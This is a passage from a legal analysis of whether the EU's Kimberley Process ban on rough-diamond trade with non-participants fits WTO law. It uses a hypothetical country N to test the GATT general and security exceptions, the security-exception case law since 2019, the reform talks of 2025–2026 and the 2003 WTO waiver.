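The seal ban shows that a measure can pass the necessity test and still fail under the general exceptions. The Appellate Body found the ban provisionally necessary to protect public morals but not justified under the chapeau, as Conconi and Voon (2015) report. The main problem was the exception for indigenous hunts, which could cause seals the same suffering as commercial hunts.

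*US–Shrimp* is closer to the diamond ban. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the United States had a legitimate aim, but it found serious faults with how American officials applied the law. They required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States, without asking whether it suited local conditions. They also refused shrimp caught by the approved methods if it came from the waters of an uncertified country. The Appellate Body found this refusal "difficult to reconcile" with the aim of protecting turtles.

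The United States had also failed to negotiate seriously with the countries that complained. It had concluded a convention to protect sea turtles with Brazil, Costa Rica, Mexico, Nicaragua and Venezuela, which showed that agreement was possible, but it made no similar effort with other shrimp exporters before banning their shrimp.

Price considered the Kimberley Process the opposite of a unilateral measure, because governments had negotiated it for two years and left it open to any country. She concluded that agreements of this kind are presumptively not discriminatory, and Pauwelyn also relied on the scheme's openness. Given the negotiations and the open membership, a panel would find it hard to describe the ban as one powerful country's attempt to impose its own rules.

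Negotiation does not answer the other criticism. N's clean parcel is in much the same position as shrimp caught by approved methods in the waters of an uncertified country. Feichtner accepts that the scheme's inclusive history might justify measures against non-participants, but argues that those measures must still not discriminate unjustifiably, and that a complete ban arguably does, because it gives no chance to prove the stones clean.

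Price argued that conditions in participants and non-participants usually differ, because conflict diamonds can more easily enter a country that does not require certificates for imports. But she acknowledged that a non-participant might adopt the same minimum standards without joining. In that case, she could rely only on the fact that the scheme was negotiated and open.

She also made joining sound easier than it is by writing that the scheme had no prerequisite entry requirements. An applicant must meet its standards and win the existing participants' approval. In the seal case, Canadian Inuit could in theory use the exception for indigenous hunts, but the Appellate Body criticised the EU for doing less to help them use it than it had done for Greenland's Inuit. If participants had ignored or blocked an application from N, the scheme's openness to new members would be a weak defence of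 the ban.

In the shrimp dispute, the United States later revised its rules to accept foreign programmes of comparable effectiveness and resumed negotiations. The Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001. The EU could cite this ruling to show that a government may make access to its market depend on another government's policies. N could reply that the revised American rules also let in shipments of shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets from countries without certification, an exception that has no equivalent in the diamond ban.

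The result therefore depends on N's own controls. If N does not check where its traders' stones come from, the relevant conditions in N and Botswana differ, and the EU would probably win on imports. If N's controls match Botswana's and outsiders can verify them, the EU would probably lose, because the only remaining difference would be membership. The EU could meet this objection by recognising equivalent controls in non-participants, but Section III(c) rules out any trade with non-participants.

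## Whether the security exceptions already allowed the ban

If the general exceptions failed, the EU could turn to GATT's security exceptions in Article XXI, which are attractive to a government defending the ban because they have no chapeau. Once a measure falls within Article XXI, N cannot object that the EU discriminates between countries in the same position. N's best argument, that its controls are as good as Botswana's, would therefore no longer help.

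The EU would have difficulty showing that Article XXI covers a ban on diamonds from a peaceful country. Lawyers who debated this in 2003 had little to rely on except the article's wording, because no WTO panel had yet applied it. Panels have since ruled on Russian transit restrictions, Saudi Arabia's treatment of a pirate broadcaster and two sets of American trade measures.

### What Article XXI covers

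Paragraph (a) cannot justify a trade ban, because it only lets a government withhold information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. The EU could use it to keep intelligence about smugglers from a panel, but would then have to win its case without that evidence.

Paragraph (b) allows a government to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in three situations. The first, (b)(i), covers actions relating to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, or the materials from which they are derived, so it plainly does not cover rough diamonds.

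Under (b)(ii), the action must relate to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". This phrase more naturally describes goods on their way to an army, such as fuel or boots, than diamonds that rebels sold to buy guns. A defender of the ban might argue that those sales indirectly supplied an army, but if the phrase covered whatever an army sells, it would also cover oil, timber and cattle. N's licensed mine supplies no army on either reading.

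The third situation, in (b)(iii), is action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Most of the modern cases concern this provision, and it is the only part of paragraph (b) on which the EU has a serious argument.

Paragraph (c) covers action that a government takes "in pursuance of its obligations under the United Nations Charter" for international peace and security. The words "it considers" appear in paragraphs (a) and (b) but not in (c), so a government cannot rely on the text to claim that it alone decides whether it has such an obligation.

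*Security Exceptions* (2025), a set of teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program, notes that the WTO's agreements on services and intellectual property contain similar exceptions. Panels therefore use rulings under one agreement to interpret the others.

### Whether the Security Council's support was enough

Pauwelyn, who also defended the ban under the general exceptions, relied on paragraph (c) of the security exceptions. The UN Security Council had just endorsed the Kimberley Process in Resolution 1459, and he thought this strengthened the case that GATT already excused the ban.

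The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 January 2003. The United Nations' *Security Council Expresses Strong Support for 'Kimberley Process'* (2003) reproduces the full text. In it, the Council "strongly supports" the scheme, welcomes the diamond industry's plans to regulate itself, stresses that the widest possible participation is essential, and "urges all Member States to actively participate". The resolution does not mention trade with non-participants, use the word "decides", or refer to Chapter VII of the Charter, the source of the Council's powers to order sanctions.

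Feichtner replied that support is not an obligation. No Council resolution required governments to join the scheme, or to carry out its non-binding rules if they did join. N's position supports this answer. The Council urged every UN member to participate, so if urging created an obligation, N and more than a hundred other countries would be violating the Charter by staying out, and nobody has suggested that they are.

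The Security Council had used mandatory language in earlier resolutions on diamonds. In Resolution 1173 of June 1998, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it ordered all states to prohibit imports of Angolan diamonds that lacked a certificate from Angola's government. Resolution 1306 of July 2000 did the same for Sierra Leone. When Belgium turned away an uncertified Angolan stone, it was carrying out a Charter obligation, and GATT Article XXI(c) would have protected it if another WTO member had complained.

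These embargoes do not cover N. Each applied to one country at war and exempted that country's certified stones. In the broader Resolution 1343 of March 2001, the Security Council ordered a ban on all rough diamonds from Liberia, even those mined elsewhere, because rebels in Sierra Leone were selling their stones through Liberia. The Council could therefore order governments to block all of a country's rough-diamond exports to stop laundering, but it never did so against countries outside the Kimberley Process.

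The UN Security Council's diamond embargoes were also temporary. The Council lifted the one on Angola in December 2002, weeks before the Kimberley Process began, and let the one on Sierra Leone lapse in June 2003. It ended the last one, on Côte d'Ivoire, in 2014, so a government can no longer cite any of them to justify refusing a shipment of rough diamonds.

### What Article 103 of the Charter adds

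Article 103 of the UN Charter gives members' obligations under the Charter priority over any conflicting obligations under other international agreements. Article 25 requires members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. In 1992, in a case Libya brought over the Lockerbie bombing, the International Court of Justice took the provisional view that Article 103 also gives those decisions priority over other treaties.

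A government obeying Resolution 1173 thus had two answers to a trade complaint. Article XXI(c) of GATT permitted its embargo, and the UN Charter would have required the embargo even if GATT had not permitted it. A WTO panel may not be able to apply Article 103 of the Charter directly, since its task is to rule on WTO agreements, but this matters little given Article XXI(c).

Article 103 of the UN Charter does not help the EU against a non-participant, because it gives priority only to obligations under the Charter. A government can ignore a UN recommendation without breaching the Charter, so it can comply with both the Charter and GATT. Article 103 does not give priority to governments' Kimberley Process commitments either, because they do not arise under the Charter.

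Price tried to give the scheme a firmer basis in the UN Charter by saying that the UN had acted under Chapter VII when the General Assembly called for a certification scheme in Resolution 55/56 of December 2000. This is doubtful, because Chapter VII gives its powers to the Security Council, and the Assembly can only recommend measures of this kind. Forty-eight countries sponsored the resolution and the Assembly adopted it unanimously, which is good evidence of political support, but it was still not binding.

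A defender could still argue that "in pursuance of" is looser than "required by". UN members have general duties to cooperate for peace, and a government that joins a scheme the Council strongly supports is arguably acting on them. Feichtner answers that paragraph (c) gives governments wide discretion once it applies, because it permits "any action", so it should apply only where the Council has bound them to act. The Council makes appeals in many resolutions, and if an appeal were enough, governments could justify almost any trade restriction by citing one.

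This strict reading has the awkward result that governments that cooperate voluntarily, with the Council's support, get less protection from GATT than governments that the Council orders to act. But the Council could have avoided this by making participation, or the ban, compulsory. All five of its permanent members had taken part in the Kimberley Process, so a binding resolution might have been possible.

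### Whose security was at stake

Pauwelyn also relied on paragraph (b), citing work that connected the diamond trade with international terrorism. The argument had some force in 2003 because press reports had linked West African diamonds to al-Qaeda. If diamonds paid for attacks on Western cities, a European government could say it was protecting its own people.

Feichtner did not find this plausible. Paragraph (b) protects a government's own essential security interests, and she could not see how the European Community's ban was essential to its member states' security. She added that the Kimberley Process does not list the fight against terrorism among its aims. According to her, K. R. Gray was also sceptical.

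Her point about the scheme's aims does not settle the question, because a government can have its own reasons for implementing an international scheme. But the factual basis for the terrorism argument weakened in 2004, when the 9/11 Commission reported that it had found no persuasive evidence that al-Qaeda funded itself with conflict diamonds.

Other participants, such as Sierra Leone, had a much better claim to the security exception. Rebels there had used diamond money to attack the capital, threatening the government's survival. Its essential security interests were clearly at stake. Canada and Japan, which joined Sierra Leone in requesting the waiver, had no comparable claim. Article XXI(b) lets each government act only to protect its own essential security interests, so the danger to Sierra Leone would not excuse a ban in Belgium or Japan.

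### How panels came to review security claims

The first ruling came out of Russia's conflict with Ukraine. From 2016, Russia required goods going by road or rail from Ukraine to Kazakhstan to enter Russia through Belarus, and it banned some goods from crossing at all. Ukraine complained to the WTO in September 2016. Russia replied that it had acted to protect its essential security in an emergency and that a panel had no authority to question this. Seventeen other WTO members took part as third parties, according to the panel's report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (WTO, 2019).

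The panel decided that it could review Russia's claim. In its view, the words "which it considers" let a government judge whether an action is necessary, but the panel must establish as fact whether a war or emergency exists. Otherwise, a government could take any action by declaring that one of the three situations in paragraph (b) existed, and listing them would serve no purpose. The panel also looked at the negotiations of 1947, when an American delegate had warned that too broad an exception would let governments pass off commercial measures as security measures.

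The panel held that an emergency means armed conflict or the latent threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability "engulfing or surrounding a state". Political or economic disagreements, however serious, count only if they also give rise to defence or military interests, or to interests in law and public order.

If there is an emergency, a government may largely define its own security interests, but must do so in good faith. The panel tied these interests to the basic functions of a state, mainly protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. The further the situation is from actual war, the more fully a government must explain its interests. The measure must also be at least "not implausible" as a way of protecting those interests, a phrase quoted by tralac, a South African trade-law centre. This low standard is much easier to meet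 than the necessity test in Article XX.

Russia won and kept its transit restrictions, although the panel rejected its argument that nobody could review them. The panel considered the situation very close to the "hard core" of war, so Russia had to explain little, and it found that the restrictions were not too remote from the emergency. Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the report in April 2019.

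### The Saudi broadcasting case

In 2017 Saudi Arabia cut ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then began showing sports events whose rights belonged to beIN, a Qatari company. Qatar complained to the WTO that Saudi Arabia was failing to protect beIN's intellectual property. Saudi Arabia invoked the WTO intellectual property agreement's security exception, which has the same wording as Article XXI(b)(iii).

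The panel's ruling of June 2020 accepted only part of the defence. It agreed that breaking off relations amid accusations of terrorism was an emergency. It also agreed that Saudi Arabia could prevent beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, because this was a plausible part of ending contact with Qatar. But it rejected the defence for the Saudi authorities' refusal to prosecute beoutQ, because it saw no plausible connection between tolerating commercial piracy and protecting the country from Qatar. The piracy had also harmed rights holders in other countries.

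Saudi Arabia appealed the panel report to the defunct Appellate Body in July 2020, so members never adopted it. Saudi Arabia and Qatar restored relations in 2021 and ended the dispute in 2022.

Under the ruling, a government must connect each measure to the emergency separately. The EU would have to explain both why it refuses N's parcel and why it refuses to sell rough stones to the workshop in N, because a defence of the Kimberley Process as a whole would not be enough.

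### The American tariffs and the Hong Kong labels

In March 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. It argued that cheap imports, which it blamed on excess production capacity around the world, were weakening industries its security depended on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each filed a WTO complaint.

The panels ruled against the United States on 9 December 2022. They found that its tariffs exceeded the limits it had agreed to and that its exemptions for certain countries breached the most-favoured-nation rule. The security defence failed because excess steel capacity, even if it worried many governments, was an economic problem and not an emergency in international relations. The panels held that such an emergency requires tensions critical or serious enough to affect how countries conduct their relations.

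Twelve days later another panel ruled on the labelling of goods from Hong Kong. After China imposed a national security law there in 2020, the United States required these goods to carry the label "China" instead of "Hong Kong". The panel accepted that the United States and other countries were seriously concerned about Hong Kong's freedoms. But it understood an emergency as a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in international relations, and it found that the situation had not reached that point because Hong Kong and the United States were still trading and cooperating in other areas.

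The United States appealed all these reports in January 2023, which left them unadopted. It did not withdraw the tariffs, and in June 2025 it raised both to 50 per cent for most countries. *Russia–Traffic in Transit* therefore remains the only one of these rulings that members have adopted. It does not formally bind later panels, but each reached the same conclusion about who determines whether an emergency exists.

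### The American view that governments judge for themselves

The United States argues instead that "which it considers" in paragraph (b) applies to everything that follows, including the three situations, so a government decides for itself whether there is an emergency. Trade lawyers call such an exception "self-judging".

Earlier GATT practice gives this view some support. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls, and GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to one, with three abstentions. Britain's delegate said that each country must be the judge in the last resort on questions of its own security. Ghana used similar language in 1961 to defend its boycott of Portuguese goods over Portugal's rule in Angola.

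But in 1949 the members heard the complaint and voted on it, which would have been unnecessary if invoking security had ended the matter. In 1975 Sweden restricted imports of footwear, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war. Many governments openly doubted this, and Sweden withdrew most of the quotas two years later. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article that covers these episodes and the dispute over the Falklands War, concludes that neither state practice nor the case law supports an entirely self-judging exception.

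Few governments supported the American position in the Russian case. The EU, China, Canada and Brazil all accepted that a panel could review at least part of a security claim. They had an obvious reason to, because a self-judging exception would let any government escape any GATT rule by invoking security. The United States replies that governments will protect their security whatever a panel decides, so rulings against them only damage the WTO.

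This argument has some merit, as the steel tariffs show. But a ruling that members adopt can also lead to authorised retaliation. If panels could not review security claims, the complainant would lose this remedy, unless it could rely on another kind of complaint.

In December 2024, the Biden administration proposed that WTO members agree that security claims were beyond review, but suggested that affected countries bring "non-violation" complaints. These let a member seek compensation when another member's lawful measure takes away benefits it could reasonably expect from that member's commitments. The member that imposed the measure need not withdraw it.

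### The reform talks of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration submitted a broader reform paper to the WTO. Shaw (2026) told the US Congress that the administration used the paper to reassert that members had always intended the exception to be self-judging. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) followed in March, just before ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon. It called for an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions in all three WTO agreements. Under that interpretation, each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether the required circumstances existed, and a panel could only "note the invocation" in its report.

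The March paper's proposal on security does not mention non-violation complaints. The IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asked whether the new administration still considered them the proper remedy. Without such complaints, small exporters would have no remedy at the WTO.

An authoritative interpretation would need the same three-quarters majority as a waiver and, in practice, consensus. Members may not use one to avoid the stricter procedure for amending the treaty. Opponents could argue that the American text would do this, because it would remove a power of review that every panel so far has found in the existing wording.

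In its paper before the conference, *EU Submission on WTO Reform*, the European Union accepted that a reformed system should accommodate different "security preferences", but wanted it to rest on enforceable rules and effective dispute settlement. According to participants quoted by Third World Network, Brazil complained that large economies' use of the security exception disrupts trade far more than the special treatment of developing countries, which the United States wants to curb.

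Ministers settled none of this in Yaoundé. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that they agreed neither a declaration nor a work plan for reform. The immediate cause was a dispute over electronic commerce. The United States would not endorse the reform text without a deal on it, according to the Centre for European Reform's *WTO reform after Yaoundé* (2026).

Talks resumed in Geneva on four tracks: decision-making, foundational issues, development and a level playing field (WTO, 2026). Essential security has no track of its own. It might belong under foundational issues, but in August the ambassador leading that track reported that many members wanted a clearer idea of what the track covered (Kanth, 2026, *Large divergences mark foundational issues*). Members discuss dispute settlement separately, and by October they had agreed only to relearn the system's history.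 They are aiming for some kind of outcome at the next ministerial conference in 2028 (Trade β Blog, 2026, *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement*). For now, a panel hearing N's complaint would have the same text as in 2003, plus the rulings since 2019.

### The diamond ban under the current test

The EU would first have to show an emergency, which would have been fairly easy in January 2003. Liberia was at war, fighting continued in eastern Congo, and the Security Council had treated the diamond wars as threats to international peace. These were largely civil wars, but they had spread across borders, and "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state" describes West Africa at the time quite well. The fact that N was at peace and on good terms with the EU would not settle the matter, because Article XXI does not require the emergency to involve the country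 that complains.

The same argument is harder to make today. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended more than twenty years ago, while the ban is permanent and not tied to any particular crisis. The EU could cite the fighting in eastern Congo, where M23 rebels captured the city of Goma in January 2025, but that group is known for profiting from coltan and gold, not diamonds. The EU could also argue that it took the measure in 2003, during an emergency, and may keep it afterwards. The text does not clearly settle whether a government may do so, but a panel would probably be reluctant to let a war that ended long ago justify a trade ban indefinitely.

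The EU would then have to identify its own essential security interests. Later rulings have strengthened Feichtner's objection most on this point. The *Russia–Traffic in Transit* panel connected such interests to protecting a state's own territory and people, and it required a fuller explanation when the emergency is further from war. The diamond wars were on another continent, but the EU could argue that they created refugees, organised crime and a risk of terrorism in Europe. A panel might regard this argument as an afterthought, because the EU's regulation refers to rebel wars and UN sanctions. The EU's January 2024 ban on Russian diamonds, introduced because of the war in Ukraine, would have a far better chance.

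If a panel accepted the EU's interests as essential security interests, N would find it hard to win its claim against the import ban. The EU would only have to show that keeping out N's diamonds was a plausible way to close a smuggling route. Unlike under Article XX, it would not have to consider N's offer of inspections.

The ban on exports would still be open to challenge. It is hard to see how Europe becomes safer when the Belgian authority stops a workshop in a peaceful country from buying conflict-free diamonds. Unless the EU had evidence that legal supplies hide smuggled stones, a panel could reject its defence of the export ban while accepting the rest, as the Saudi panel did with the failure to prosecute beoutQ.

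Sierra Leone would have passed the whole test in 2003, at least for imports that might have helped rebels to launder stones. But the ban depended on the big buyers and trading centres, including Antwerp. Most of them were far from the fighting, so a defence available mainly to countries at war or next to one would not have protected the scheme where it most needed protection.

Under the interpretation that the United States wants, all of them would win simply by invoking their essential security. N could not contest whether there was an emergency or whether its diamonds were linked to anyone's safety. If members also adopted the remedy proposed in 2024, N could bring a non-violation complaint, but it would have to prove that the EU's trade commitments had led it to reasonably expect to sell rough diamonds there. The EU could keep the ban even if N won that complaint.

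## What the 2003 waiver says and how it was obtained

Canada and several other governments asked WTO members to suspend the rules for the diamond ban because a panel might decide that GATT's exceptions did not cover it. Article IX:3 of the agreement that established the WTO lets members waive an obligation in "exceptional circumstances". The General Council granted the waiver on 15 May 2003 in decision WT/L/518.

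### The power to waive an obligation

Before 1995, a waiver needed only two-thirds of the votes cast, provided these came from more than half of the members (GATT Article XXV:5, reprinted in the WTO's guide to GATT practice). Article IX:3 of the WTO Agreement instead requires three-quarters of all members, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against. With the current 166 members, a waiver needs 125 votes, however many governments vote. If only 130 voted, the old rule would require 87.

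Even if all 86 countries in the Kimberley Process belonged to the WTO and voted together, they would need 39 more votes to reach the required 125. All 39 would have to come from countries that the ban shuts out.

A single government can block consensus on a waiver, but defeating one in a vote takes 42 governments. If a member had objected in May 2003, another could have asked for a vote, as Feichtner notes, and supporters would then have needed a three-quarters majority.

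Article IX:3 does not define "exceptional circumstances". According to Czubik's Polish law article on the diamond waiver, *Zakaz handlu diamentami pochodzącymi z terytoriów objętych konfliktami zbrojnymi* (2005), working parties under the old GATT interpreted the phrase fairly narrowly. They looked for a serious disruption of a country's whole economy that affected only one country or at most a few.Measures that broke the rules also had to be necessary to cure the disruption, and to be needed only for a short time. GATT members refused several waiver requests because they saw no such circumstances.

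The diamond ban does not fit that description, because it has no end date, dozens of governments apply it, and most of them faced no economic crisis. But members had long used waivers much more freely. Feichtner cites counts of 115 waivers under the old GATT and 138 decisions to grant or extend one between 1995 and September 2002. The largest group lets governments adopt new customs codes before they have updated their tariff commitments, and many of these decisions cover a list of countries at once. According to Feichtner, the requirement of exceptional circumstances has never limited what members could waive.

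Article IX:4 adds conditions that the old GATT lacked. Every waiver must have an end date, so no single waiver can cover a permanent ban indefinitely. If a waiver lasts longer than a year, members must review it annually. At the review, Czubik explains, they check whether the circumstances that justified the waiver still exist and whether governments are applying it properly. They may then extend it, change it or end it early.

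### How Canada came to ask for one

Governments in the Kimberley Process held a workshop on WTO conformity from 15 to 17 February 2002. Feichtner cites a paper from that workshop by the scheme's chair as evidence that the governments already saw a possible conflict with Articles I, XI and XIII. At the Ottawa meeting a month later, they let the negotiations continue without settling what to do about the possible conflict.

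*Confusion Greets KP Startup* (2003), a campaigners' account in the conflict-diamond newsletter *Other Facets*, describes two camps that formed during the year over whether the ban needed a waiver. Switzerland and the European Commission argued that the WTO's own safeguards for human security would protect the scheme from a challenge, so the ban broke no rule and needed no waiver. Canada led the governments that saw the scheme as a restriction on trade and wanted a waiver.

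They had not agreed by the time ministers adopted the scheme at Interlaken on 5 November. Six days later Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone sent their request to the WTO anyway. Other Facets called this "unilateral action" and complained that it had added to the confusion. The newsletter also listed the argument over WTO rules among the reasons for the scheme's slow start.

The choice of sponsors probably helped. Sierra Leone had suffered the kind of war the scheme was meant to prevent, so other members could not easily dismiss the request as a project of rich importers.

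### What governments said in the goods council

A request to waive a GATT rule goes first to the Council for Trade in Goods, which includes all WTO members and oversees the goods agreements. By the time the Council met on 22 November 2002, Australia, Brazil, the Philippines, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates had joined the request.

According to the WTO's published minutes, Canada's delegate called the waiver request "a rather unique request to deal with a unique situation". He said that the ban on trade with non-participants was essential to the scheme, and that without a waiver the governments applying the ban could not be certain that nobody would challenge it. He argued that a waiver dealt with the question openly and gave legal certainty, but he did not concede that the ban was unlawful.

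The United States supported the request in principle. Its delegate said that the United States did not want to exclude any country, and asked to hear from any WTO member that traded rough diamonds but did not yet intend to implement the scheme. The minutes record no reply from any such member.

Nobody opposed the waiver outright, but most of the other speakers wanted more time or more talks. The European Communities (EC), as the EU was called at the WTO, backed the scheme but said the waiver request raised "various important and sensitive issues", without naming them. Switzerland also wanted consultations. India agreed in principle but was still checking the details at home. The Czech delegate hoped for a solution that all participants could share. This was a real concern, because if some governments sought a waiver and others declared it unnecessary, participants would have justified the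 same ban on different legal grounds. The chairman asked Canada to consult and come back.

Feichtner traces the next steps from the council's later minutes. Thirty delegations attended consultations on 16 January 2003, and the council formally took up the request on 23 January. An informal meeting open to every member followed on 18 February, and the council formally considered the request again on 26 February. Between the two formal meetings, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1459, which strongly supported the scheme.

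On 26 February the goods council agreed by consensus, according to JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, which cited an Associated Press story. That was 107 days after the request, although Article IX:3 allows only 90 for this stage. Israel, South Korea and the United States had joined the sponsors by then, so the WTO's *Report (2003) of the Council for Trade in Goods* (2003) lists eleven requesting members. The General Council adopted the decision on 15 May, four and a half months after the scheme had started.

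### Why the sceptics asked to be covered

The European Commission issued a press release, *EU welcomes WTO green light for Kimberley System to block blood diamonds* (2003), on the day of the General Council's decision. The Commission had spent much of the previous year arguing that the scheme did not need WTO approval. According to Feichtner's dates, the EC notified the WTO on 6 May that it wanted the waiver to cover it, and Switzerland did so on 8 May, both before the General Council adopted the decision.

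A government could accept the waiver and still tell a panel that it had never needed one, because of a sentence in the preamble. The sentence states that the decision does not prejudge whether measures under the scheme comply with WTO rules, including the exceptions, and that members grant the waiver "for reasons of legal certainty". Feichtner attributes this wording to the Swiss and European view.

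Staying out of the waiver would also have been risky for the EC. N cannot usefully sue a government that has the waiver, so it would look for one that does not. If Canada, Israel and the United States had been covered and the EC had not, the EC would have been the obvious choice, because Antwerp was among the world's largest diamond markets. The EC would then have had to defend the whole scheme with arguments that had failed to convince its own partners.

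### What the decision covers

The rest of the preamble explains why members thought the case exceptional. It refers to "the extraordinary humanitarian nature of this issue" (quoted from the WTO's website by Rediff, 2003) and to the effect of diamond-financed wars on people's safety. Czubik notes that it also mentions the weapons bought with diamond money and the UN resolutions on the subject. These reasons would not meet the old working parties' test, because they concern suffering in the countries at war rather than disruption in the economies of most governments using the waiver.

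The waiver itself is in paragraphs 1 and 2, which cover exports and imports respectively. They suspend Article I:1, Article XI:1 and Article XIII:1, the three provisions on which N would rely, for measures that are "necessary to prohibit" exports of rough diamonds to non-participants or imports from them, and that are consistent with the Kimberley Process. *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Waiver Certification* (Bush, 2003) summarised both paragraphs for the US Congress, whose diamond law could not take effect without either a waiver or a binding Security Council decision.

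"Necessary" is a much weaker requirement in the waiver than in Article XX. The measure need only be necessary to prohibit trade with non-participants, not to protect public morals or human life. N's offer of inspections does not show that the ban is unnecessary, because inspections would allow the trade to continue. N therefore loses its best argument, as does a non-participant whose controls are better than Botswana's.

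The word "necessary" still excludes some measures. If Belgian officials could enforce the ban by sending N's parcel back, but instead confiscated it and sold the stones, N could argue that the confiscation went beyond what the prohibition required.

The second condition, consistency with the scheme, gives the Kimberley Process document a legal role that its drafters avoided. The document says only that participants "should" refuse trade with non-participants, but the waiver covers a government's measure only if the measure stays within what the document provides. If N complained, a panel might have to interpret the document to decide whether the EU's measure did so.

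That could matter when participants disagree about who belongs to the scheme. When the Republic of Congo was removed from the list of participants in 2004, it could have argued that the scheme's Chair had no power to expel it and that a ban on its diamonds was therefore inconsistent with the scheme. The EU had the better argument, that participant status depends on meeting the minimum requirements, but would have had to defend that position before trade judges.

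N could try something similar if it had applied to join and met every requirement, but one participant had vetoed it. A ban that depended on breaking the document's commitment to non-discriminatory participation is hard to call consistent with the scheme. But the document also bars trade with all non-participants, regardless of why they are outside the scheme, and a panel might base its decision on that rule alone.

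### Who has the waiver, and for how long

An annex to the decision names the eleven members that requested it. One of them was the Philippines, which is now a non-participant.

Under paragraph 3, any other member that implements the scheme can obtain the same cover by notifying the Council for Trade in Goods, without needing anyone's consent. By early December 2003 ten had done so, according to the WTO's annual report on the council: the EC, Switzerland, Taiwan, Mauritius, Croatia and five countries that were about to join the EU or would join in 2007. That brought the number of members covered to 21.

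India, China and South Africa are not among them, though India and China had told the goods council that they were fully committed to the scheme and South Africa chaired it. The waiver protects only the participants it covers, so in December 2003 N could have sued any of these three, and they would have had to rely on the exceptions. A government could get coverage by sending a short letter to Geneva, and could presumably have done so as soon as a complaint looked likely.

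Paragraph 4 requires governments using the waiver to notify the WTO of the measures that implement the scheme. Compliance was poor at first. The same report lists notifications from Australia, Brazil and Canada, and one from Venezuela, which is not among the 21. A complainant might argue that a government that fails to notify loses the waiver's protection, since notification is one of the waiver's terms. But N's loss comes from the ban, not from the missing notification, and a panel could well treat the failure as a separate and minor breach.

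WTO members adopted the waiver in May 2003 but applied it from 1 January, the day the scheme began. Other Facets reported that Canada, India and Switzerland were among the few countries ready to enforce the scheme in January, and that the EU followed on 13 February. Without the earlier date, the waiver would not have covered their measures for the first months. The practical gain was small, because WTO rulings normally require a government to change its future conduct and do not compensate for past losses.

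The first waiver expired on 31 December 2006. A commentator for IDEX Online welcomed the date as a "window" for the industry to reconsider the scheme, and predicted that conflict diamonds would surely no longer be a problem by then. Members have since extended the waiver several times, including to the end of 2024 (WTO, 2020).

### Why panels read waivers narrowly

The drafters had good reason to name each of the three GATT provisions. In the 1990s the EC gave bananas from former colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific better access to its market than bananas from Latin America. The EC had a waiver for preferences under the Lomé Convention, its trade and aid agreement with those countries, but the waiver named only Article I:1. Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and the United States complained, among other things, that the way the EC divided its import quotas breached Article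 XIII.

In *EC–Bananas III*, the EC argued that its waiver of Article I:1 must also cover Article XIII, since both articles deal with discrimination and a preference is of little use without access to the quota. The panel largely agreed, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding in 1997. It reasoned that waivers are exceptional and subject to strict discipline, so the waiver did not extend to Article XIII, however closely the two articles were connected.

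In a later report in the same dispute, which Feichtner quotes, the Appellate Body held that a waiver relieves a member of "a particular obligation" for a limited time and neither modifies the agreements nor creates new law. Feichtner objects that this disregards how members have used waivers. They have written general rules through them, as in the 1971 decision that allowed tariff preferences for developing countries, and the diamond waiver is open to the entire membership.

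She is right about practice, but a government can still safely assume only what the narrow reading allows. Under the bananas ruling, a waiver of Article XI:1 alone would have left N's discrimination claims intact. The ruling would also count against the EU if it argued that the diamond waiver must cover a fourth provision for the ban to work.

### Complaints that remain possible

A government covered by the waiver can still face a complaint over anything outside its terms. If the EU refused N's polished stones or jewellery, N could bring all three of its original claims, because the waiver covers only rough diamonds. N could also bring them if the EU admitted its rough stones but charged a special duty on them. The waiver permits only a prohibition, even though most exporters would much prefer a duty.

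N could also rely on GATT provisions that the waiver does not mention. Suppose its mine sells a parcel to a buyer in another non-participant, and Belgian officials detain the stones while they are being transferred between planes in Brussels. N could invoke Article V, which guarantees freedom of transit and was the subject of Ukraine's complaint against Russia. The EU could answer that it was neither importing nor exporting the stones, but this would hurt its case, because the waiver covers only measures that prohibit imports or exports, and the EU would then have to rely on the exceptions.

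Article X, which requires members to publish their trade rules and administer them reasonably, also remains in force. It would help N if officials in Antwerp held a parcel of its diamonds for months without giving a reason, but it would not require them to let the diamonds in.

Paragraph 7 of the waiver preserves members' ordinary rights to consultation and dispute settlement. Feichtner points out that these safeguards apply to measures that comply with the waiver as well as to those that exceed it. Even if the EU does exactly what the waiver permits, N could therefore bring a non-violation complaint under GATT Article XXIII:1(b) over the loss of sales that an EU tariff promise had led it to expect.

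The classic successful complaint of this kind was decided in 1990. The EEC had promised in the 1960s to admit oilseeds duty-free, and later began subsidising processors that bought European ones. The United States complained, and the panel found that the subsidies had impaired the value of the promise, whether or not they broke any other rule. N could make the same argument if the EU had promised duty-free entry for rough diamonds in the trade round that ended in 1994. Nobody expected a certification scheme then, and the UN did not impose its first diamond embargo until 1998.

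This complaint depends on whether N joined the WTO before the ban began. If N joined in 2010, the ban was already in place, and N could hardly argue that it had expected to sell to Antwerp. N would also have to show what it had lost, which Article XI:1 does not require and which is difficult for a mine that has never been allowed to compete.

A complaint from the same year shows how hard it is to challenge a measure covered by a waiver. In 1955 GATT members had allowed the United States to restrict farm imports, and the EEC challenged its limits on products containing sugar. The panel agreed that waivers should be read narrowly, but found that the restrictions fell within the terms of this one. It also accepted that a waiver does not rule out a non-violation complaint, but rejected the EEC's because the EEC had not shown which benefits the restrictions had impaired.

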